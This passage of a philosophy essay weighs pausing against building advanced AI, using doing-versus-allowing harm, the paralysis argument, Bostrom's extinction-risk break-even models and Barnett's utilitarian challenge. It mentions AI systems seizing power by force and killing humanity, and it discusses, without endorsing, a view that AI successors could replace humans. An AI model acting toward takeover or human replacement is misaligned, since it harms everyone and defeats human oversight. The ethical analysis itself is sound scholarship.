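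The ambulance would be much less objectionable if every resident had agreed to it. But we cannot require everyone's consent to AI development, because a single refusal would then stop it, and the same rule would stop nearly every large project. Häggström accepts this and asks instead for collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it. He thinks we have had no such elections. A government that imposed a pause would also act without the consent of many people affected, so it would need an electoral mandate too, though perhaps a weaker one if it only prevented others from taking the risk.

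### The paralysis argument

A shopper who drives out to buy milk seems to endanger nobody beyond the people on the road. MacAskill and Mogensen argue that, because of what will happen long afterwards, the asymmetry would forbid the trip:

1. The drive slightly delays other people. Some of them will conceive a child that day, and a delay of a few milliseconds can change which of about 200 million sperm fertilizes the egg. So a trip like this may well cause a different person to be born.
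2. That person goes on to affect others, including who else is born, so the effects of the trip keep growing. Some of them will be fatal. The average American motorist has three or four accidents in a lifetime, and about three accidents in a thousand involve a death, so roughly one motorist in a hundred will be in a fatal crash.
3. The trip will also prevent deaths that would otherwise have happened. The shopper has no reason to expect that it will prevent more deaths than it causes, or fewer.
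4. If she drives, she does these harms. If she sits still at home, she merely allows whatever harms occur.
5. Doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it, and reasons against harming people are stronger than reasons for benefiting them. The lives she saves therefore don't make up for the lives she takes.
6. These distant effects matter far more than the milk.

It follows that she should do as little as possible. MacAskill and Mogensen support the fifth step with an example about enchanted dice. If you roll them, you get a dollar, and you either save a life or kill someone, with about equal chances. A deontologist would tell you not to roll.

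Some invented weights show how the steps combine. Let each death the shopper causes count as –2, each death she allows as –1, and each life saved as +1, whether she saves it or merely allows it to be saved. If she drives and causes a thousand deaths while preventing a thousand, the total is –1,000. If she stays at home and allows a thousand people to die and a thousand to be saved, the total is zero.

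MacAskill and Mogensen think it is absurd to conclude that we should stay at home, and that deontologists must either revise the asymmetries or accept a very demanding life. Someone who worked to prevent human extinction, for example, would be permitted to act, because she would be aiming at benefits as large as the unforeseeable harms. But because "your every motion must be at the service of posterity", she could do little else.

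### Excusing the shopper

A good reply to this argument would excuse the shopper without also excusing people who knowingly endanger others. James Lenman suggests that we can normally disregard effects that even a very conscientious person could not foresee. But the shopper can foresee that her trip will lead to deaths, though not whose. Unruh compares her to someone who tips an unknown chemical into a well, knowing only that it will eventually turn poisonous. That person has a strong reason not to do it, even without knowing who will drink the water or when.

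Complicated causes don't stop an act from counting as doing harm, either. Suppose a magician shows you a box full of millions of mechanisms and tells you that if you press the button on top, the person in the middle of the front row will die. If you press it and she dies, you have killed her, even if no one ever understands how.

The philosopher David O'Brien suggested limiting the special reason against doing harm to harms that people intend or use as a means, as Richard Yetter Chappell reports in *The Paralysis of Deontology?* (2021). The shopper may then drive, because she doesn't intend anybody's death. But neither do AI companies, or the driver who runs over the trapped man on his way to save five. If O'Brien's suggestion were accepted, any objection critics of building AI could make to doing harm would also apply to allowing it.

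Chappell suspects that our intuitions mostly respond to how vivid the victim is. We care about the man on the road because we can see him, and not about somebody who will die in a car crash in three hundred years. If vividness were the whole explanation, the asymmetry would be poorly justified, because being easy to picture is a poor reason for extra protection.

Unruh (2023), in *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences*, offers a better explanation. She explores the view that, other things being equal, the reason against doing harm is no stronger than the reason against allowing it when someone's behaviour doesn't increase anyone's *ex ante* risk of harm, meaning the risk as judged at the time of acting.

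She had argued for this in her 2020 thesis with three versions of a story about Ann and a motorway bridge. If Ann puts a rock on the rail, where it will probably fall onto the road, she does something seriously wrong. If a rock is already there and she doesn't remove it, she merely allows harm. In the third version, she replaces a rock that is already there with an identical one. The new rock will fall at a different moment and hit a different car, so if it kills a driver, Ann has killed him, even though she has not made the road more dangerous for anyone.

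According to Unruh, the shopper is like Ann when Ann replaces the rock, because for any particular person in the distant future, the trip is as likely to prevent an early death as to cause one. The asymmetry therefore gives the shopper no special reason to stay at home, and she may make the trip.

This seems right about the shopper, but the same condition may excuse some people it shouldn't. In an example from MacAskill and Mogensen, an arms dealer sells weapons to a dictator who will use them to murder civilians. The dictator would otherwise buy them from a competitor, so the sale raises nobody's risk, yet the dealer should refuse. Franz the torturer, whose colleague Hans was ready to take his place, could use the same excuse. Unruh thinks our intuitions about such cases partly reflect doubt about whether the victim would have died anyway. In real life there is always some doubt, so Franz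 raises the risk to his prisoner. That is a fair point about actual torturers, but Franz seems hardly less guilty if we stipulate that Hans would certainly have taken his place.

*Deontology, the paralysis argument and altruistic longtermism*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, replies that the argument works only if the asymmetry between harms and benefits is strong enough. Most deontologists think it permissible to have a child, which also leads to countless unforeseeable harms and benefits, so they must believe either that the asymmetry is fairly weak or that the benefits are much larger than the harms. With the invented weights, if a trip caused a thousand deaths and three thousand benefits of the same size, the benefits would outweigh the deaths.

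In another of the essay's examples, you cut off a driver called Eric in traffic, without knowing that he is on his way to rob a bank. He arrives a few minutes late and the robbery goes differently, but you have not harmed the people in the bank. This supports Unruh's idea that changing which harm occurs differs from making harm more likely.

The same author doubts that working for posterity would let anyone avoid paralysis. Whatever makes a long human future more likely also makes a future of enormous suffering more likely, and if harms count for much more than benefits, even a small chance of such a future would rule the work out. If that is right, MacAskill and Mogensen's argument also rules out the escape they propose, and deontologists have more reason to prefer a reply like Unruh's.

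### Developers and the shopper's excuse

Building AI would change who is born, and so would pausing it, because a company's researchers would take other jobs, move to other cities and get stuck in different traffic. MacAskill and Mogensen remark that even someone who wanted to seal herself off from the world in a bomb shelter in Utah would first have to travel there. Their argument therefore gives a company little reason to prefer pausing to building.

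Some unforeseeable effects of AI, however, are unlike those of a shopping trip. Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), distinguishes simple from complex uncertainty about the future. In simple cases, we have no reason to expect an act to turn out well rather than badly in the long run. *The Cluelessness Objection* gives the example of saving a stranger's life, which might cause a genocide thousands of years from now or prevent one. We can reasonably ignore both possibilities. In complex cases, we have real reasons on each side and don't know how to weigh them.

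AI is a complex case. It might protect our descendants from pandemics, or it might help a dictatorship last for centuries, and nobody knows how to weigh these possibilities against each other. The same is true of a long pause, which could give researchers time to make AI safe or could leave humanity exposed to some other danger. Unlike the shopper, neither side can assume that its unforeseeable effects cancel out. One response is to set aside the consequences we are clueless about, and *Bracketing Cluelessness*, by Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, develops ways of doing so. We would then have to judge building and pausing mainly by the harms we can foresee.

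Extinction caused by AI is one of those harms. Häggström and many others have described how it could happen, and its victims would include people alive now. This also matters for philosophers who give distant people less protection. Floris (2026) thinks that future people already have rights, but weaker ones than present people have. His view would give less weight to the shopper's distant harms, but not to the danger a company creates for people alive now.

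A developer who increases the risk of extinction increases everybody's ex ante risk of dying, so Unruh's exception doesn't apply. The developer is like Ann, who puts a rock on an empty rail. Developers therefore can't defend themselves by arguing that everything we do leads to deaths somewhere, as in the paralysis argument, because most of what we do doesn't increase anyone's ex ante risk of dying.

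Developers could still say that a rival would build the same system anyway, so they are only replacing one rock with another. This is the best use a developer could make of Unruh's view, but the facts rarely fit it. The rival usually hasn't built its system yet, so there is no rock on the rail to replace. Even when it has, building a second dangerous system doesn't remove the first, so Ann would be adding a new rock next to the old one. A company that really did replace a dangerous system with a safer one would lower everyone's risk, and the asymmetry would give it no special reason to stop.

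The difference between foreseen and unforeseeable harm thus restores the first half of Russell's and Häggström's verdict, that building dangerous AI needs a much stronger justification than an ordinary risky activity does. It does not restore the claim that a pause wrongs nobody, because the deaths that a long pause would allow are also foreseeable. Doctors can estimate roughly how many people will die of each cancer next year, though not how many of them AI would have saved. Nobody can make even a rough estimate like that for extinction. A company that pauses voluntarily can say that it merely allows these deaths. A government that bans AI may be lowering the patients' chances by its own act, so, like the developer, it can't use the shopper's excuse. It has to justify the ban by the danger to everyone else.

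## Pausing and building compared by outcomes alone

If the equivalence thesis is true, neither side in the AI debate can defend itself by saying that it merely allowed people to die. When strangers are at risk whether we pause or build, the natural question is which policy would leave people with more life.

### Surgery instead of roulette

Bostrom tried to work this out in a February 2026 working paper. He thinks Russian roulette is the wrong comparison because someone who refuses to play is safe, whereas nobody is safe without AI. About 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, and the rest of us will die within decades. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. Without surgery, the patient can expect to live several months, with a small but growing chance of a fatal heart attack each day. Surgery is much more likely to kill him immediately, but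 if it works he will have many years of better health.

In Bostrom's simplest model, we can launch superintelligence now or never. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, since global life expectancy is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. If the launch succeeds, he assumes that medicine will keep everyone's risk of dying as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. If that risk stays constant, average remaining life is 1 / 0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years.

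Let *x* be the probability that the launch kills everyone. People can then expect (1 – *x*) × 1,400 years if they launch and 40 if they don't, so launching gives them more life if:

(1 – *x*) × 1,400 > 40, or *x* < 1 – 40/1,400 ≈ 97%

The result depends heavily on the figure of 1,400 years. If superintelligence gave people only 20 extra years, so that they had 60 left instead of 40, the limit would be 1 – 40/60, or about 33%. The result also depends on how much people value years in the distant future. Bostrom tries a discount rate of 3% a year, which makes 40 expected years worth about 18.2 years and 1,400 worth about 32.6. The limit is then 1 – 18.2/32.6, or about 44%.

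| Assumptions about life after a successful launch | Extinction risk below which launching beats never launching |
|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97% |
| 1,400 years, discounted at 3% a year | 44% |
| 60 years | 33% |
| 60 years, each twice as good as a year now | 67% |

The simple model also treats a doubled lifespan as twice as valuable. As Bostrom admits, few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining years or kill them immediately. He gives later years less weight in some of his other models. When a reader objected to the 97% figure, he replied that it describes when life expectancy rises, not which risks are acceptable.

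In a more realistic model, Bostrom lets people choose when to launch and assumes that safety research reduces the risk by a fixed proportion each year. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is about eight months. If it starts at 50%, the best delay is about nine years. He expects researchers to learn most once they can test the finished system, so he recommends developing it quickly and then pausing for some months or a few years before releasing it widely.

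### What a one-year pause must achieve

The 97% figure comes from comparing a launch now with no launch ever, so it doesn't count against a short pause. Someone could prefer a 90% risk of extinction to never having superintelligence and still want to wait a year if waiting would reduce the risk to 80%.

Suppose that AI would prevent every death from the day it arrived, and that only people alive today count. A year's pause would then lead to about 62 million deaths (170,000 a day for 365 days), or 0.76% of the world's 8.2 billion people. Extinction would kill all 8.2 billion. So the pause saves more lives than it loses if it reduces the probability of extinction by more than about 0.76 percentage points, for example from 10% to 9%.

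The required reduction in risk is smaller if AI would prevent fewer deaths. If it would prevent only one death in ten, a reduction of less than 0.08 percentage points would be enough. The required reduction is also slightly smaller when the risk of extinction is high. If that risk is 10%, a tenth of the patients whom the pause fails to save would have died in the catastrophe anyway, so the required reduction is about 0.69 points.

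Barnett made a similar calculation in an argument with an opponent of rapid development. He supposed that AI had a 2% chance of causing extinction and that a ten-year pause would halve it. At about 68 million deaths a year, the pause would lead to 680 million deaths, or 8.3% of the population, and reduce the risk of extinction by one percentage point. His opponent conceded that pausing would be a mistake if it reduced the risk by less than about one point a year and future people counted for nothing, but expected a considerably larger reduction. That left them disagreeing about how quickly researchers could make AI safer, which they could debate without a theory of doing and allowing.

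The break-even figure also suggests that Bostrom's recommended delays are too short. His timing model uses a constant risk of dying, which must be 1 in 40, or 2.5% a year, to leave people with 40 years on average. That is more than three times the present death rate of 0.76%, because most people alive today are fairly young and will die much later. If we put 0.76% into his formula, the best delay for a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year is about eleven years instead of eight months. The true answer would be somewhat lower than eleven years, because today's population will die at a faster rate as it ages, but eight months still looks far too short.

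### Counting harms done ten times

Now suppose the asymmetry is true after all, and a harm someone does counts ten times as much as the same harm she merely allows. The number is invented, but it shows how much the asymmetry could matter.

A company that builds AI does harm if its system kills everyone, while a company that pauses allows patients to die. If doing harm counts ten times as much as allowing it, the 8.2 billion possible victims of AI count as 82 billion, and the 62 million patients still count as 62 million. The company should then pause for a year if that would reduce the risk by more than about 0.08 percentage points.

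Giving more weight to doing harm than to allowing it can favour the patients when a government is considering a ban. On Quinn's account, a government does harm to patients if it bans AI, but merely allows the deaths that AI causes if it leaves developers alone. If harm done counts ten times as much as harm allowed, the 62 million patients count as 620 million, and a one-year ban has to reduce the risk by more than 7.6 percentage points to outweigh the harm to them.

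| How the deaths count | Reduction in extinction risk that justifies a one-year pause |
|---|---|
| All deaths count equally | More than 0.76 points |
| Deaths caused by AI count ten times (a company deciding whether to build) | More than 0.08 points |
| Deaths of patients count ten times (a government deciding whether to impose a ban) | More than 7.6 points |

The weight changes the company's decision only if the pause would reduce the risk by between 0.08 and 0.76 points. At 0.3 points, for example, a company that counts all deaths equally should build, while one that uses the weight should pause. The weight changes the government's decision only if the reduction is between 0.76 and 7.6 points. At 10 points, both should stop AI with or without the weight, and at 0.01 points, neither should.

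These ranges are plausible. For example, a 20% risk that falls by a tenth in a year falls by 2 percentage points. With the extra weight on doing harm, the company should then pause, but the government should not force it to. Someone who finds this combination absurd could follow Barry and Øverland and count the ban as enabling harm instead of doing it. If enabled harms counted three times, the ban would need to reduce the risk by about 2.3 points.

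A weight of ten would also rule out some bans. A pause cannot remove more risk than there is, so someone who puts the total risk of extinction at 5% could not support even a one-year ban, however much researchers would learn from it. If she counted deaths equally, she could support the ban provided it removed about a sixth of that risk.

### How a pause could backfire

All these figures assume that a pause would make AI safer. Bostrom lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do damage beyond delaying the benefits. A pause that came too early might look pointless, and people would then refuse to pause later when it mattered. An exemption for national security could move the work from civilian companies to militaries, which are more secretive and more interested in destructive uses of AI. If governments ignored warnings about AI and nothing went wrong, the people who gave the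 warnings would lose credibility. A pause would also leave the world exposed for longer to the dangers of existing AI, including some that better systems might have helped to control.

One reader in the discussion of Bostrom's paper replied that many of these are ways of failing to pause, since companies that continue their work in secret or in another country haven't stopped. The reader also pointed out that governments control nuclear material and chemical weapons without having become totalitarian. The second point is a good answer to the fear of oppressive enforcement, at least while training an advanced model requires a large data centre. The first is less helpful to a legislature, which can pass a law but can't ensure that it succeeds. Suppose a ban has an even chance of reducing the risk by 3 percentage points or raising it by 2. On average it reduces the risk by half a point, which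 isn't enough to justify a year's delay if deaths count equally and AI would prevent all of them.

Bostrom is least worried about a pause in which the leading developer uses its lead to take extra precautions. Such a pause needs no regulator and ends when a competitor catches up, so it is unlikely to become permanent. He notes that no developer now leads by more than a few months. He sees more danger in a moratorium imposed by one government, and thinks that a strict international ban would make it harder for armies to continue developing AI but easier for the pause to become permanent. He therefore prefers voluntary pauses to enforced ones, as many believers in the asymmetry would, but only because of their likely outcomes. He also says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

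### Counting people who do not exist yet

Bostrom's model counts only people who already exist, but an earlier calculation he made in 2003 counted everyone who might ever live. He estimated that our part of the universe could support so many people that more than ten trillion possible lives are lost for every second of delay in settling it.

Bostrom nevertheless concluded that reducing existential risk matters more than avoiding delay. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of 10 million years would waste less than 1% of the time available, whereas extinction would waste all of it. Reducing existential risk by a single percentage point would therefore be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. By the same reasoning, a one-year pause has to reduce the risk by only a ten-millionth of a point to be worthwhile. If we gave the loss from delay ten times the weight because a ban counts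 as doing harm, the pause would still have to reduce the risk by only a millionth of a point, so the asymmetry between doing and allowing harm could hardly ever change the answer.

The case for waiting is weaker if AI would also protect humanity from other existential risks. Suppose that these risks add up to 0.1% a year and that superintelligence would remove them. To be worthwhile, a one-year pause would then have to reduce the risk from AI by more than 0.1 percentage points, even if we count all future people. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs a single risk from launching AI against background risks of this kind. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also found that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even greater risks, so better safety techniques might encourage them to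 launch sooner.

Bostrom recognized in 2003 that people who care only about those already alive have to balance speed against safety, so his two results answer different questions and are consistent. Most of us probably care to some extent about both existing people and future generations. One of Bostrom's readers reran his timing model assuming people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. For the 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year, the delay rose from eight months to eleven years, and people could still expect to live about another 1,000 years. When the reader assumed people would give up half their life expectancy, every delay was at least 28 years.

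Another reader doubted that people would make such sacrifices, since birth rates are falling and political debate is mostly about the living. In one survey, respondents who were asked directly did not consider extinction uniquely bad. This is reasonable evidence that few people value possible future lives as highly as present ones. But the 2026 model gives future lives no value at all, and even someone who has no children and saves nothing for old age can be horrified by the thought that there will be no more people.

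Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, says Bostrom's decision to leave future people for later work infuriates him. He thinks it lets Bostrom publish a reckless argument and then, if anyone complains, say he was only finding out where one moral view leads. Bostrom does say that he would not endorse the view as the whole truth, and that ethics may be so complicated that we have to study one part at a time. This is a fair defence of the calculations but a weaker defence of the surgery analogy, which he presents in his conclusion as simply the appropriate one. A failed operation kills a patient who was dying anyway, while an AI catastrophe could also prevent future people from being born.

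### Whether the case for delay is utilitarian

Utilitarians think that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being, no matter who has it. People who want to delay AI often use Bostrom's 2003 reasoning, but Barnett denies that their argument is utilitarian, although it sounds that way. An asteroid that killed everyone would leave no civilization, whereas AI systems that killed everyone might build their own, with enormous numbers of thinking beings. An impartial utilitarian has no reason to prefer humans to other beings who live equally well. Barnett concludes that the usual argument for delay depends on attachment to the human species.

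He still thinks extinction would be a disaster for the people who died. But the same people would benefit from faster medical progress, so if only their interests count, we must again compare the two death tolls. He accepts that a utilitarian could argue for delay by showing that AI systems would not be conscious or would suffer terribly, but he complains that advocates of delay seldom try to show this.

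Some of Barnett's readers replied that AI systems might have no experiences, or might fill the universe with something worthless. He answered that they might equally well create more value than we would, and that ignorance is no reason to favour delay. One reader pointed out that some utilitarians want to satisfy preferences rather than produce happiness. People alive today overwhelmingly want humanity to continue, while AI systems that haven't been built have no preferences to satisfy. Another thought that AI systems that had seized power by force would make poor successors, and that people who took their time could choose better ones.

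Barnett is right that the 2003 argument needs a further premise. Bostrom defined an existential risk as a threat to Earth-originating intelligent life or its potential, and AI systems built by humans might count as such life. But the missing premise can be weak. Suppose we expect a future run by AI systems that killed us to be 10% less valuable than a human one. Reducing that risk by one percentage point would then be worth a tenth as much as reducing the risk of total extinction by one point, which would still justify a delay of more than a million years. If we expected the AI future to be 10% more valuable, the same reasoning would favor letting AI systems replace us as soon as possible. An impartial utilitarian therefore has to decide which future would be better, and nobody has much evidence about that.

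This uncertainty favours delay more than Barnett thinks, because extinction is irreversible. If people pause and later learn that AI systems would have better lives than humans, they can still create those systems. Barnett worries that a pause would entrench human control so that people would never give it up. That may happen, but people could at least change their minds.

### Killing 97% of people

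Bostrom notes that the risk in his model can also represent the share of humanity that a launch is expected to kill. One reader used this to object that if it is worth taking a 97% chance that everybody dies, it should also be worth killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. For every hundred people, the three survivors would live 4,200 years in total, compared with 4,000 for all hundred if nobody did anything. The reader expects almost everyone to find such killing abhorrent, and adds that the gamble is even worse than the killing if we care at all about future generations, because the surviving 3% could have children.

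The objection also applies with a less extreme figure. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% of its value each year, the best time to launch in the timing model is when the risk has fallen to about 32%. The corresponding massacre would kill around 2.6 billion people.

Bostrom replied that allowing technological progress may differ morally from killing people by lottery, but this fails if the equivalence thesis is true. He also said that a lottery gives people equal chances but very unequal lives, and that some people object to such inequality. If they are right, it would be better in one respect if the surviving 3% died too, which is hard to believe.

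Some of our horror probably comes from the killing. To take the killing out of the case, suppose a plague is about to kill 97% of humanity and will leave the survivors immune to ageing. A health minister has enough vaccine to stop it. It would be monstrous for her to let the plague spread on the grounds that the survivors would enjoy more years in total. She would only be allowing the deaths, so a person who rejects the asymmetry between doing and allowing harm can still share the reader's reaction.

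If the plague chooses its survivors at random, everyone has the same 3% chance of a very long life, as they do in the gamble on AI. A defender of the model then couldn't object that only the plague sacrifices most people for the benefit of a few. Most of us don't seem to judge such policies by adding up expected years of life, even when we set aside the difference between doing and allowing harm. Someone who compares outcomes could agree, and give more weight to losing 40 years than to gaining 40 years on top of a thousand.

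### Whether the patient has agreed

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected that Bostrom's analysis leaves out the patient's preferences and has a social planner schedule the operation. People want more than long and pleasant lives. They may want their children to grow up, or to live in a world they understand. Bostrom answered that the patient presumably makes the final decision, and that working out the risks and benefits can help him make it.

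This is a good answer for one patient, but superintelligence would be a single operation on eight billion people with different prospects. As Bostrom acknowledges, the old, the sick and the poor have more reason to want it soon. If we discount future years by 3%, a person with 10 years left gains from an immediate launch if the risk of extinction is below about 76%. For a person with 60 years left, the limit is about 34%. At a risk of 50%, an immediate launch would force on the second person an operation that only the first would choose.

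Häggström doubts that most people would accept anything like these risks. If asked what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept in return for living to 1,000, he expects they would question the asker's sanity rather than answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. Bostrom could say that people are confused about what they want. Häggström calls that paternalism, and he rejects it when it means taking a 95% chance of killing everyone in return for a small chance of giving them very long lives. He therefore asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence.

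The equivalence thesis weakens this demand if the demand rests on the usual rule that we need people's consent before we do something to them, but not before we leave them alone. If doing harm is no worse than allowing it, it is difficult to see why developers should need a majority before they build while governments need none before they let 62 million people a year die of causes that AI might have prevented. Neither the sick people who would have to wait for AI nor the healthy people it would put at risk have consented. Someone who accepts the equivalence thesis can still believe that the public should decide, but she would have to put both policies to a vote without treating either as the default. If the vote were tied, she could not conclude that developers should hold back, whereas someone who believed in the asymmetry could.
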